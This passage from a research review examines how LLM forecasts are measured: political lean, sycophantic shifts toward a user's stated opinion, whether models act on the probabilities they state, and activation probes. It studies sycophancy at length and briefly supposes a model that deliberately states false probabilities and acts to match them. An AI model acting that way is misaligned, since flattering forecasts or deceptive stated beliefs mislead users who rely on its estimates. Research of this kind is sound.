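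Any difference between the two answers must come from the label, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If polls have tended to underestimate Republicans in similar races, a forecaster should give a Republican a better chance than a Democrat with the same polls. Only outcomes can show whether the adjustment is right, and the altered version of a race has no outcome. So the researcher also needs real races, with each question asked both ways ("Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?").

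Suppose that over 300 two-candidate races from six elections, a model gives the Democrat an average 57% chance of winning and the Republican 49%. These add up to 106%, so the model tends to give high numbers. Correcting for that tendency gives the Democrats an average chance of (57 + 100 − 49) / 2 = 54%. If Democrats won 50% of the races, the model's signed error is 4 points in their favour.

Races within one election tend to go the same way, so three hundred races may not be enough to establish a lean of that size. If unforeseeable national swings move the Democrats' share of these races by about 10 points from one election to the next, the standard error over six elections is about 10 / √6, or 4 points, and the apparent lean could easily be luck. Using elections from several countries would help. Comparing two models on the same races would also help, because both are compared with the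 same results and the luck cancels out.

Market prices can substitute for outcomes because they are available immediately, but they can also be biased. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports that Polymarket prices overestimated Russian territorial gains in Ukraine by 3.5 percentage points. An unbiased model would have looked 3.5 points too favourable to Ukraine when measured against those prices.

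The same design would improve on forecasts about rival presidents. American states often pass similar laws under governors of different parties, so a researcher could find pairs of comparable tax cuts, one signed by a Democrat and one by a Republican, and ask a model to forecast each state's revenue two years later. Both laws would take effect, so both forecasts could be checked against actual revenue. If the model expected too much revenue after the Democrats' tax cuts and too little after the Republicans', and swapping the governors' parties in the prompt moved its forecasts accordingly, that would be good evidence of a political lean in its predictions about policy.

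## Separating sycophancy from a reasonable change of forecast

A model can reasonably move its forecast towards a user's opinion, because the opinion may be evidence. Suppose a model gives a housing bill a 40% chance of passing, and the user then says, "I think it will pass." People who follow a parliament predict its votes better than chance, so a sensible forecaster would raise the number somewhat. Sycophancy is any movement beyond what the opinion justifies.

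Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified change. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 40% chance means odds of 0.67. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the user is to say "it will pass" if the bill is going to pass than if it isn't. A user who is right about 60% of such votes, whichever way they go, has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the forecast should rise to 50%. For a user who is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the forecast should rise to 73%. If the user has only read articles that the model has already taken into account, their opinion should change the forecast very little, if at all. A new forecast of 60% could therefore be too low for one user and too high for another.

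### Comparing a user with a third party

In *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) estimate both how much a model's forecast changes and how much of that change is justified, using a method they later named BASIL. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and forecasts how it will end, for example whether a negotiation will produce a deal. For each conversation, another language model invents a scenario that would make the outcome more likely, such as both negotiators being willing to compromise.

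The model under test then makes the forecast from three versions of the question. The neutral version includes an instruction to suppose that the scenario happens. In the third-party version, a person with a randomly chosen first name believes that there will be a deal because the scenario happens. The user version replaces the name with "I". The model also estimates the chance of a deal when the scenario isn't mentioned (the prior), the chance of the scenario, and the chance of the scenario given a deal. Bayes' rule gives the forecast that these three numbers imply.

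In an invented example, the prior probability of a deal is 0.40, and the scenario has a 0.60 chance if there is a deal and a 0.30 chance if there isn't. The overall chance of the scenario is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.42, so the implied forecast of a deal given the scenario is 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57. The model stated these forecasts:

| Version | Forecast | Log-odds | Shift from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
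| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.405 | |
| Third party | 0.68 | 0.754 | +0.35 |
| User | 0.80 | 1.386 | +0.63 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, evidence of a given strength shifts every forecast by the same amount. The scenario itself should shift the log-odds by ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69. The shifts in the table add up to 0.98, so the words "I believe" have moved the forecast further than the scenario should.

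BASIL treats the extra 0.63 as sycophancy, because only the speaker has changed. This assumes the user is no better informed than a stranger. But a user who pastes half a negotiation into a chatbot may be one of the negotiators, and would then know whether they intend to accept the offer.

The implied forecast also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it is 0.57 in all three versions. If the third party's opinion deserves some weight, 0.68 could be a better forecast than 0.57, but BASIL counts the difference as an error. The direct questions also differ in wording, since the neutral version presents the scenario as a fact and the other two present it as someone's reason. Comparing the third-party version with the user version avoids this problem.

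The implied forecast is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the model put the chance of the scenario at 0.30 instead of 0.42, the implied forecast would be 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, and the user version would look perfectly rational. In practice, about 17% of the implied forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Atwell and colleagues had to exclude another 6% because the model gave the scenario a probability of 0.

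### When a user's opinion reduces the error

The 2026 revision of the paper gives results for six models without special training. The results combine the conversations with judgements about whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, so they don't isolate the effect on forecasts. The table shows what changed when the user replaced the third party. Its last two columns give the change in typical distance from the implied forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1.

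| Model | Log-odds shift, asked for a percentage | Log-odds shift, asked "how many times out of ten" | Error where the model had moved too little | Error where it had moved too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.16 | −0.80 | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.55 | +1.16 | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4 | +0.29 | +0.41 | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.40 | +0.89 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
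| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.15 | +0.28 | −0.09 | +0.03 |

When asked for a percentage, all six models moved their forecasts further for the user. Haiku's shift would raise a forecast of 50% to 54%, and the smallest Llama model's would raise it to 76%. But when asked how many times out of ten they would predict the outcome, the smallest Llama model moved away from the user and Mistral showed no difference. A sycophancy score therefore depends on the question format as well as the model, as response bias does.

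The user's opinion reduced the error wherever a model had moved too little, mostly because the extra movement brought its forecast closer to the implied one. If the implied forecast is 0.57 and the model forecasts 0.45 when the opinion is a third party's and 0.55 when it is the user's, its error falls from 12 points to 2, although the user has given no better reason than the third party did. Atwell and colleagues say that sycophancy can hide a reasoning fault in this way. The shift in log-odds is therefore better evidence of sycophancy than the change in error.

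Some of the apparent faults may come from the invented scenarios, since a model isn't at fault if it doesn't raise its forecast after an irrelevant one. Two people checked whether the scenarios for the conversations were coherent, plausible and likely to favour the outcome, and approved only 80% and 74% of them.

### Excess weight within ordinary updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models follow users for much the same reason that they follow other claims in a prompt. On this view, sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's claim too much weight. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who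 made the claim.

The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a credible source, such as a textbook or a lookup tool, than when the user believed it. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's.

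Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were not tailoring their answers to the audience. To check that the models could use what they were told about the audience, the researchers also included a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would see the reply. The experiment doesn't show that training for approval played no part, because a habit learned that way could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

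In a further test, half the suggested answers were wrong, and the other half would have corrected a model's initial mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's low rate with users is therefore weak evidence that it is less sycophantic, because the rate largely reflects a general tendency to keep its initial answer.

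Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its initial answers. But confidence can't explain why the same model also became less responsive to reliable sources when Shapira and colleagues instructed it to resist the user's influence. The instructions hadn't mentioned those sources.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used only examples of sycophancy to pick out 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then set those weights to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of pressure from the user, Llama gave way 38% of the time instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Both models performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source would have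 corrected a mistake.

When the researchers chose the weights using examples of reliable sources instead of sycophancy, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the same attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, transmit a user's preferred answer however the user phrases it.

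Some of the updating that pruning removed may have been excessive. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. It is then 0.9 / 0.033 = 27 times as likely to name a given option when that option is correct as when it is wrong, which justifies a shift of ln 27 ≈ 3.3 in log-odds. When reliable sources suggested the right answer, Llama's log-odds for it rose by 6.1 and Qwen's by 24.9. A textbook deserves more trust than 90%, but a shift of 24.9 would require a source that is practically never wrong. After pruning, Llama's shift was 2.9, closer to 3.3. The pruned model corrected fewer of its mistakes, so pruning did remove some useful updating, but the original model's response was a poor standard for how much updating is reasonable.

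All these questions were factual, so the results may not carry over to forecasts. When a fact is well established in a model's training data, a user's denial is little reason to change the answer. The result of next month's vote isn't in any model's training data, and the user may have read news from after the cutoff, so the user's opinion should usually count for more. Counting changed answers would also miss small shifts, such as a forecast that moves from 40% to 48%.

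### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers mostly address different questions. BASIL measures how much more weight a model gives to a user than to a third party, while Shapira and colleagues ask why a model gives weight to either. Shapira and colleagues also found that their models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in seven small models. Agreement with a wrong answer was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was in the first person than in the third.

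The accounts differ over a model that gives everyone's opinion too much weight. If the third-party forecast in the invented example were also 0.80, the extra shift for the user would be zero, and by that measure the model would not be sycophantic. Yet an unsupported opinion would still have raised the forecast from 0.60 to 0.80, and giving strangers' opinions too much weight as well doesn't justify the model's answer to the user. The extra shift measures special treatment of the user, which is only one possible source of sycophancy.

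Evidence about whether models respond to credibility is also conflicting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 points for any model. The newer and larger models that Shapira and colleagues tested were sensitive to a source's reliability. The kind of claim also differed, because anyone can call themselves a professor, which is weaker evidence than a textbook. Even so, a good forecaster would normally give a self-described professor a little more weight than a self-described beginner.

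One of Shapira and colleagues' own results fits their account poorly. If models respond to apparent evidence, a user's wish should barely affect their answers, because a wish about an exam answer contains almost no evidence. The researchers tried prompts such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Before pruning, Llama gave way 58% of the time when users expressed a wish and 57% when they stated beliefs or doubts. For Qwen, the rates were 74% and 51%. The comparison is rough because the formats differed, and the models may have treated the wish as an instruction. Still, excess weight on evidence can't be the whole explanation for these two small models.

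### Whether a neutral prompt exists

Measuring a shift from a neutral forecast requires a version of the question that expresses no view, which is hard to write. People rarely ask whether a particular bank will fail by Friday unless there has been some sign of trouble, so the question is weak evidence that the bank is in trouble. The word "still" in "Will the bill still pass?" suggests that something has gone wrong. But some changes of wording express no view, such as OptimismBench's switch from "a person" to "you", which gave the model no opinion to follow.

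In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) avoid the need for a neutral prompt by comparing two opposite nudges. After a question such as "Do video games make kids smarter?", they add either "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case". Their score is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes after a nudge towards yes) / P(yes after a nudge towards no)],

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. If a model answers yes to 60% of questions after the first kind of nudge and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. On debate questions, the average was 0.66 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.64 for Llama 4 Scout, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06, so it leaned slightly against the nudges.

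Some of the nudges are leading questions, which imply a view without stating it. In a task where models choose the better of two answers, A and B, "Isn't it certainly A?" had almost no effect on Llama (0.02), while "Consider that it's certainly A" had a large effect (1.83). On the debate topics, leading questions affected Gemma (0.10 to 0.32), but less than statements and commands did.

Bhalla and Gligorić treat the whole difference as sycophancy because the nudges add no facts. This is reasonable for moral and debate questions, where a stranger's certainty is poor evidence. In forecasting, certainty can be better evidence, since a user who is certain that a company will announce a merger may work there. BASIL and SWAY would classify the same change in a forecast differently, because BASIL allows a third party's opinion to have some effect before it counts the rest as sycophancy.

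Telling a model not to be sycophantic doesn't make its answer neutral either. It made Llama follow the nudges more, and it made Haiku and Claude Opus 4.6 lean against them. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, with ten worked examples, worked better. This brought most scores close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model checked for this, still responded to real evidence.

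*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses a range of user attitudes instead of a pair of nudges. For each of 349 claims, the researchers wrote 32 prompts ranging from sceptical to convinced, and had other models judge how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's. In ordinary conversation, the leading models' scores ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model's expressed confidence in a claim could rise from about 40% to 60% if the user seems 80% sure of it instead of 20% sure.

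Views that users took for granted had a larger effect. Every model's score rose when the prompts assigned a task that assumed something about the claim, and Fable 5's reached 19. For the housing bill, such a prompt would be "Draft our budget for the year after the bill passes." Models should normally accept a task's premise, so Botas and colleagues included only prompts where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user.

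Their results also depended on which of two models wrote the prompts. Every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. No single wording can serve as the neutral baseline, so a researcher should use several wordings of each version.

### Testing a single forecast

*CheatBench* (2026) includes a simple test of sycophancy in forecasts. In one example, the model is asked how likely it is that a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will be approved by 2040, once with no opinion attached, once by a believer and once by a sceptic. The seven questions were selected because forecasts moved in both directions during screening, so the test can show that sycophancy occurs but not how common it is. In another item, the user mentions being about to invest in a particular AI company and asks for the chance that the AI bubble will burst. A stake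 like this is useful because it can prompt sycophancy but provides little evidence about the outcome.

A fuller test would compare several speakers, each of whom expresses both views in separate conversations. All versions should include the same news articles and a statement that the user and the other reader have seen nothing else. In this invented example, the model gives the housing bill a 40% chance when the prompt contains no opinion.

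| Added to the question | Forecast if "pass" | Forecast if "fail" | Weight | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another reader's opinion | 43% | 37% | 0.13 | 53% |
| The user's opinion | 55% | 27% | 0.60 | 65% |
| The user's hope | 48% | 33% | 0.31 | 58% |
| Opinion of a forecaster who is right 80% of the time | 60% | 23% | 0.81 | 69% |
| Opinion of a forecaster who is right 50% of the time | 45% | 35% | 0.21 | 55% |

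The weight w is half the difference in log-odds between the two forecasts. It doesn't depend on the model's forecast when the prompt contains no opinion, so calculating it doesn't require a neutral prompt. The implied accuracy, 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), is how often the speaker would have to be right, whichever way the vote goes, to justify that weight.

This model's forecasts change as if the user were right 65% of the time and another reader of the same articles were right 53% of the time. Because both have the same information, the gap is evidence of sycophancy. The effect of the user's hope is also evidence of sycophancy, since a hope should have an implied accuracy of about 50% unless the user can influence the outcome, as a member of parliament with a vote on the bill could. The model also gives too little weight to the good forecaster and too much to the one who does no better than a coin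 toss. An instruction to trust opinions less would therefore correct the excess weight on the poor forecaster but make the model underweight the good one even more.

Other patterns would have different explanations.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the forecaster with a good record has much effect | The model discounts unsupported opinions but still updates on good ones |
| No speaker has much effect | The model is reluctant to change its forecast, as Opus 5 was with its answers |
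| Every speaker has a large effect, even the one who is right half the time | The model gives too much weight to any claim in the prompt |
| The forecast rises whether the user says "pass" or "fail" | The model has a response bias towards higher numbers when the user gives an opinion |
| The forecast moves away from the user's opinion | The model overcorrects for sycophancy |
| The user's effect shrinks when only a private grader will see the forecast | The model adapts its answer to its audience |

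If the user gives a reason, the test needs one more comparison. Suppose the user says, "The sponsor has resigned, so I think the bill will fail." The researcher should also give the model a news report of the resignation without any opinion. If the forecast falls from 40% to 20% in both cases, that would show that the model is responding to the resignation. If it falls to 20% after the report but to 8% after the user's message, the additional fall comes from the opinion or from the user having expressed it. The researcher could separate those two effects by attributing the same words to someone other than the user.

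The model's answers will also vary by chance. If repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, 20 answers to each version give the weight a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to distinguish the user's weight of 0.60 from the other reader's 0.13, but not to distinguish a weight of 0.05 from zero. More repetitions would reduce this error. Finding out whether the model treats users the same way on other subjects would require running the same comparisons on many unrelated events.

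## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model can give the same probability however a question is worded without using that probability for anything else, so a stable answer may not predict what the model does. Suppose it gives the housing bill a 70% chance of passing in response to ten wordings of the question, perhaps because its training text contained that figure. In a new conversation, a builder asks it for a spending plan, and it writes one that makes sense only if the bill fails.

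Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should be mostly accurate on questions the model ought to know about (accuracy). It should obey the rules of probability and stay the same when a question is reworded (coherence). It should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it to produce its output (use). They argue that coherence alone is not enough, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe instead of what is true could also answer consistently. The 70% forecast for the housing bill does not meet the use criterion.

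Economists offer people bets to check whether they act on their stated beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for models, which can't receive the money and may have no preference for it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with two tests that don't require knowing a model's preferences.

### What an action reveals beyond the stated probability

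Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. Their independence test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decisions reveal about the outcome. If it does, the decision should not help to predict the outcome once the probability is known. Let p be the stated probability of an illness, a the action, and θ the truth (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not). The condition is

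Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p) for every action a.

In this invented example, a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treats | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Model does not treat | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the model fails the test. The gap of 25 points is almost four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Something in the patients' descriptions, such as an abnormal heart trace, affected the decisions without affecting the stated probability. If 60% of both groups were ill, the stated 30% would be far too low, but the model would pass.

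The test works for any fixed preferences about treatment. One doctor might treat patients at a 10% risk and another only above 60%. A third might have no firm threshold and treat some of the patients at 30% more or less at random. None of them has further information about which patients at a given risk are ill, so among patients at the same risk, those treated should be ill no more often than the others.

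Yamin and colleagues assume that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, a preference for treating particular patients could explain any set of decisions. But the assumption can be wrong. A model might treat older patients more readily because heart disease is more dangerous for them, and might also underestimate how often they have it. Among patients given a 30% chance of illness, those treated would then be older and more often ill than those left untreated, and the model would fail the test even if 30% was its real estimate for each of them.

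### Whether choices follow the stated probability

A model that stated random numbers and took random actions would pass the independence test. The monotonicity test rules out such a model by requiring choices to shift systematically as the stated probability rises. If the only options are treating and not treating, the share of patients treated should rise. A third option, such as declining to make a diagnosis, complicates the test because the share of cases where the model chooses it may rise and then fall.

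The test therefore combines the shares. Let qₐ(p) be the share of patients at stated probability p for whom the model takes action a. Let u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) be the value of that action for an ill and a healthy patient, and let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0). The condition is that

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

never falls as p rises, and rises whenever the shares change.

The researchers don't know the values dₐ, so they search for any set of values, not all equal, that satisfies the condition. A model fails only if no such set exists. The shares below are invented.

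| Stated probability | Diagnose illness | Decline | Rule out illness | m(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.825 |

With values of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three actions, m(p) rises throughout, so this model passes. If the model chose each action as often at 60% as at 10%, it would fail whatever the values, because m(p) would be the same at both probabilities.

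The condition follows from a loose definition of rational choice. The expected value of action a is u(a, 0) + p·dₐ. Yamin and colleagues suppose that an agent picks its shares to maximise the average expected value minus a cost C, which allows for habit and randomness. At p, the agent does at least as well with its chosen shares as it would with the ones it chooses at p′, and the reverse holds at p′. Adding these two inequalities cancels C and leaves

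(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0,

so m cannot fall when p rises. They also prove that the two tests together are complete. Any data that satisfy both conditions could have come from an agent of this kind that believed the stated probabilities.

### Results from four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. One task used real heart disease records from a New York hospital, and another used real diabetes records from an American health survey. The other two, about fever and crying in children, used simulated patients from a probability model that a pediatric specialist had built. In each task, the models received 200 cases five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

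All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the independence test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions.

| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
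| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not for heart disease, where knowing the action improved the predictions by 10% to 22% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. A small percentage improvement can also correspond to a large difference between patients. In the invented example, knowing the action reduces the squared error by only 7%, from 0.21 to 0.195, although the treated patients are more than twice as likely to be ill. If all patients resembled those in the example, GPT-5's 4.9% would mean a gap of about 21 points between treated and untreated patients.

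Random variation in the stated probabilities may explain part of the failure. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 10 points. Suppose a model would usually give one patient 40% and another 20%, but happens to give both 30%. If its decisions, made in separate conversations, reflect its usual estimates, it will treat the first patient more often, and that patient is more likely to be ill. The model would then fail the test because a single answer is an imprecise measure of its estimate. Averaging many answers for each patient before running the test would show how much of the discrepancy remains.

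The models did better on the monotonicity test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and only Llama on fever clearly failed. In the other six, including all four for diabetes, choices did not clearly move in the wrong direction, but the evidence that they shifted steadily in the right direction was too weak for a pass.

### Applying the tests to public events

Unlike in forecasting, a patient is already ill or healthy when the model makes a diagnosis. Medical records also contain thousands of comparable cases, while public events are less alike and their outcomes are often linked. Lookahead leakage could distort the independence test too. If a model recalled an outcome when making a decision but not when stating a probability, its decision would contain information about the outcome that its stated probability lacked.

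To apply these tests to a language model, a researcher could ask it for probabilities on several hundred unrelated, unresolved events. In a separate conversation for each event, the researcher would offer the model a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. If the model acts on the probabilities it states, then among events it put at 60%, those it buys tickets for should happen as often as those it declines. It should also buy a larger share of tickets as the stated probability rises, and the researcher can check this before any event resolves.

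If the researcher charges the current market price and reveals it only in the betting conversation, the model's purchases may reflect information contained in that price. The model could then fail the independence test even if it had stated its best estimate. The researcher can avoid this by using a fixed price or by showing the market price in both conversations.

### Bets on Metaculus questions

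Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' bets with their stated probabilities on 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After asking a model for its probability, they showed it a market probability and asked how much of $100 it would bet, and on which side.

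A forecaster should bet on yes if its probability p is higher than the market's probability m, and on no if p is lower. The researchers used two goals, maximising expected money and maximising the expected logarithm of money. For the second goal, the best stake on yes is a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of the forecaster's money. A model that gives 60% when the market gives 30% should bet 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43% of its money.

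Models bet on the side favoured by their stated probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been. Each model's choices of side agreed closely under the two goals, so they were not just noise.

Seeing the market probability could reasonably change a model's estimate, but this doesn't explain bets on the wrong side. A model that gave a probability of 60% might lower it to 45% after seeing a market probability of 30%. It should still bet on yes, but about $21 instead of $43.

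A misunderstanding of betting is a better candidate. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives 80% should bet on no, because yes is overpriced. If it instead bets on the outcome it considers more likely, it will choose yes, using its stated probability in the wrong way. As a check, Pal and colleagues had the models bet on a fair coin at a market probability of 25% for heads, and most could bet correctly. That check would miss this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

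The prompts may have added to the errors. The coin prompt contains an incorrect example, in which a model that believes the probability is 15% when the market probability is 25% should bet $13.3 on no. The correct stake is 0.10 / 0.25 of the money, or $40. The printed prompt for the Metaculus questions has only one worked example, a bet on yes, which might encourage bets on that side. One version of the paper also describes a prompt that presented the market as fair, which would give a model no reason to prefer either side. The prompt printed in a later version presents the market as inefficient.

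Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for eliciting probabilities may be faulty, that models may have no fixed confidence behind their decisions, or both. Sorting the bets by whether the stated probability was above 50%, as well as by whether it was above the market's, would show how much of the mismatch came from models betting on the outcome they had given the higher probability.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use bets to measure whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. They calculate the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This doesn't measure whether the model acts on them.

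### Decisions with stated payoffs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models decline to answer exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost λ points, and declining scored zero. A model with confidence c gains on average from answering only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model should answer only if its confidence is above 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on a very hard exam was 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, yet its decisions about whether to answer agreed with its confidence on only 19% of questions. Instructing models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

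Yamin and colleagues' tests would not detect this fault, because an action that never changes carries no information about the truth, and some set of preferences can make it reasonable at any stated probability. Stating the payoffs exposes the fault, but the researcher must then assume that the model is trying to earn points. A model whose training rewarded answering every question might ignore the payoffs.

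Newer models' decisions are more consistent with the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. The cases concerned whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Three questions asked how likely the answer was, and 13 asked for decisions.

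Most of the decisions came in sets of equivalent choices. One set included an instruction to act if the probability was above 20%, a bet that would win four points or lose one, and a decision where the penalty for a missed case was four times that for a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the average result should switch from not acting to acting at 20% in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. Their formula for each decision is

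log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are constants for that decision and β is positive. Because the formula treats each answer as a noisy reading of z, some randomness in the answers doesn't count as inconsistency. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best models' stated probabilities alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power (above chance) of all the other answers combined.

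GPT-5.6 Terra also switched close to the thresholds in its prompts. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched at different points for equivalent decisions, and models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. An aversion to betting could explain that higher requirement even if nothing is wrong with the stated probabilities. Of the three settings, the social science experiments are the closest to forecasting, but they had already taken place. If a model remembered a result from training, its 16 answers would agree, but this wouldn't show that it acts on uncertain forecasts.

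The reasoning a model writes before answering can also change its estimate. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers for a case. A forecast and a bet from separate conversations may therefore disagree because the model reasoned differently, even if it would have acted on either estimate. Asking for both in one conversation can make them agree artificially, since the model can match its bet to the number it has just written.

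### Behaving as if it believed

Passing such tests shows that a model behaves as if it believed its stated probabilities, which may not be the same as believing them. Yamin and colleagues liken a pass to failing to disprove that the model believes them. A simple program with a table of probabilities and the rule "treat above 40%" could pass both of their tests. So could a model that deliberately stated false probabilities and chose its actions to match.

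How much this matters depends on the theory of belief. According to interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder discuss without endorsing, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. On this view, there is nothing more to belief that the tests could miss, although a sceptic can accept every prediction and still reject the theory. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that the model uses, and would test for it by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. In 2024, they doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in language models. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt for the most capable models, at least for single decisions about yes/no questions.

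In the thin sense, belief requires only consistent statements and matching actions, so even the program with the table has beliefs. Counting the deceptive model as believing its false probabilities is more troubling, because they would predict its actions only while it kept up the deception. Behavioural tests could expose the deception only in a situation where acting on a false probability would work against the model's goals.

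## What internal activations show about a forecast

Each layer of a language model computes several thousand activations for every token of text. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text or the model. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

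p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from thousands of examples, label each one (for instance, as a right or wrong answer) and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. The labels determine what the probe's output means, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates the chance that an answer is right, regardless of the confidence expressed in the model's output.

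### Better calibration than the stated probability

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained such probes on models that forecast world events. The study came from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and Eternis, which built the main model tested, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The questions are open-ended, such as where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing (the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts include five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

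The table compares those stated probabilities with the probes' estimates on about 3,000 answers to new questions. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

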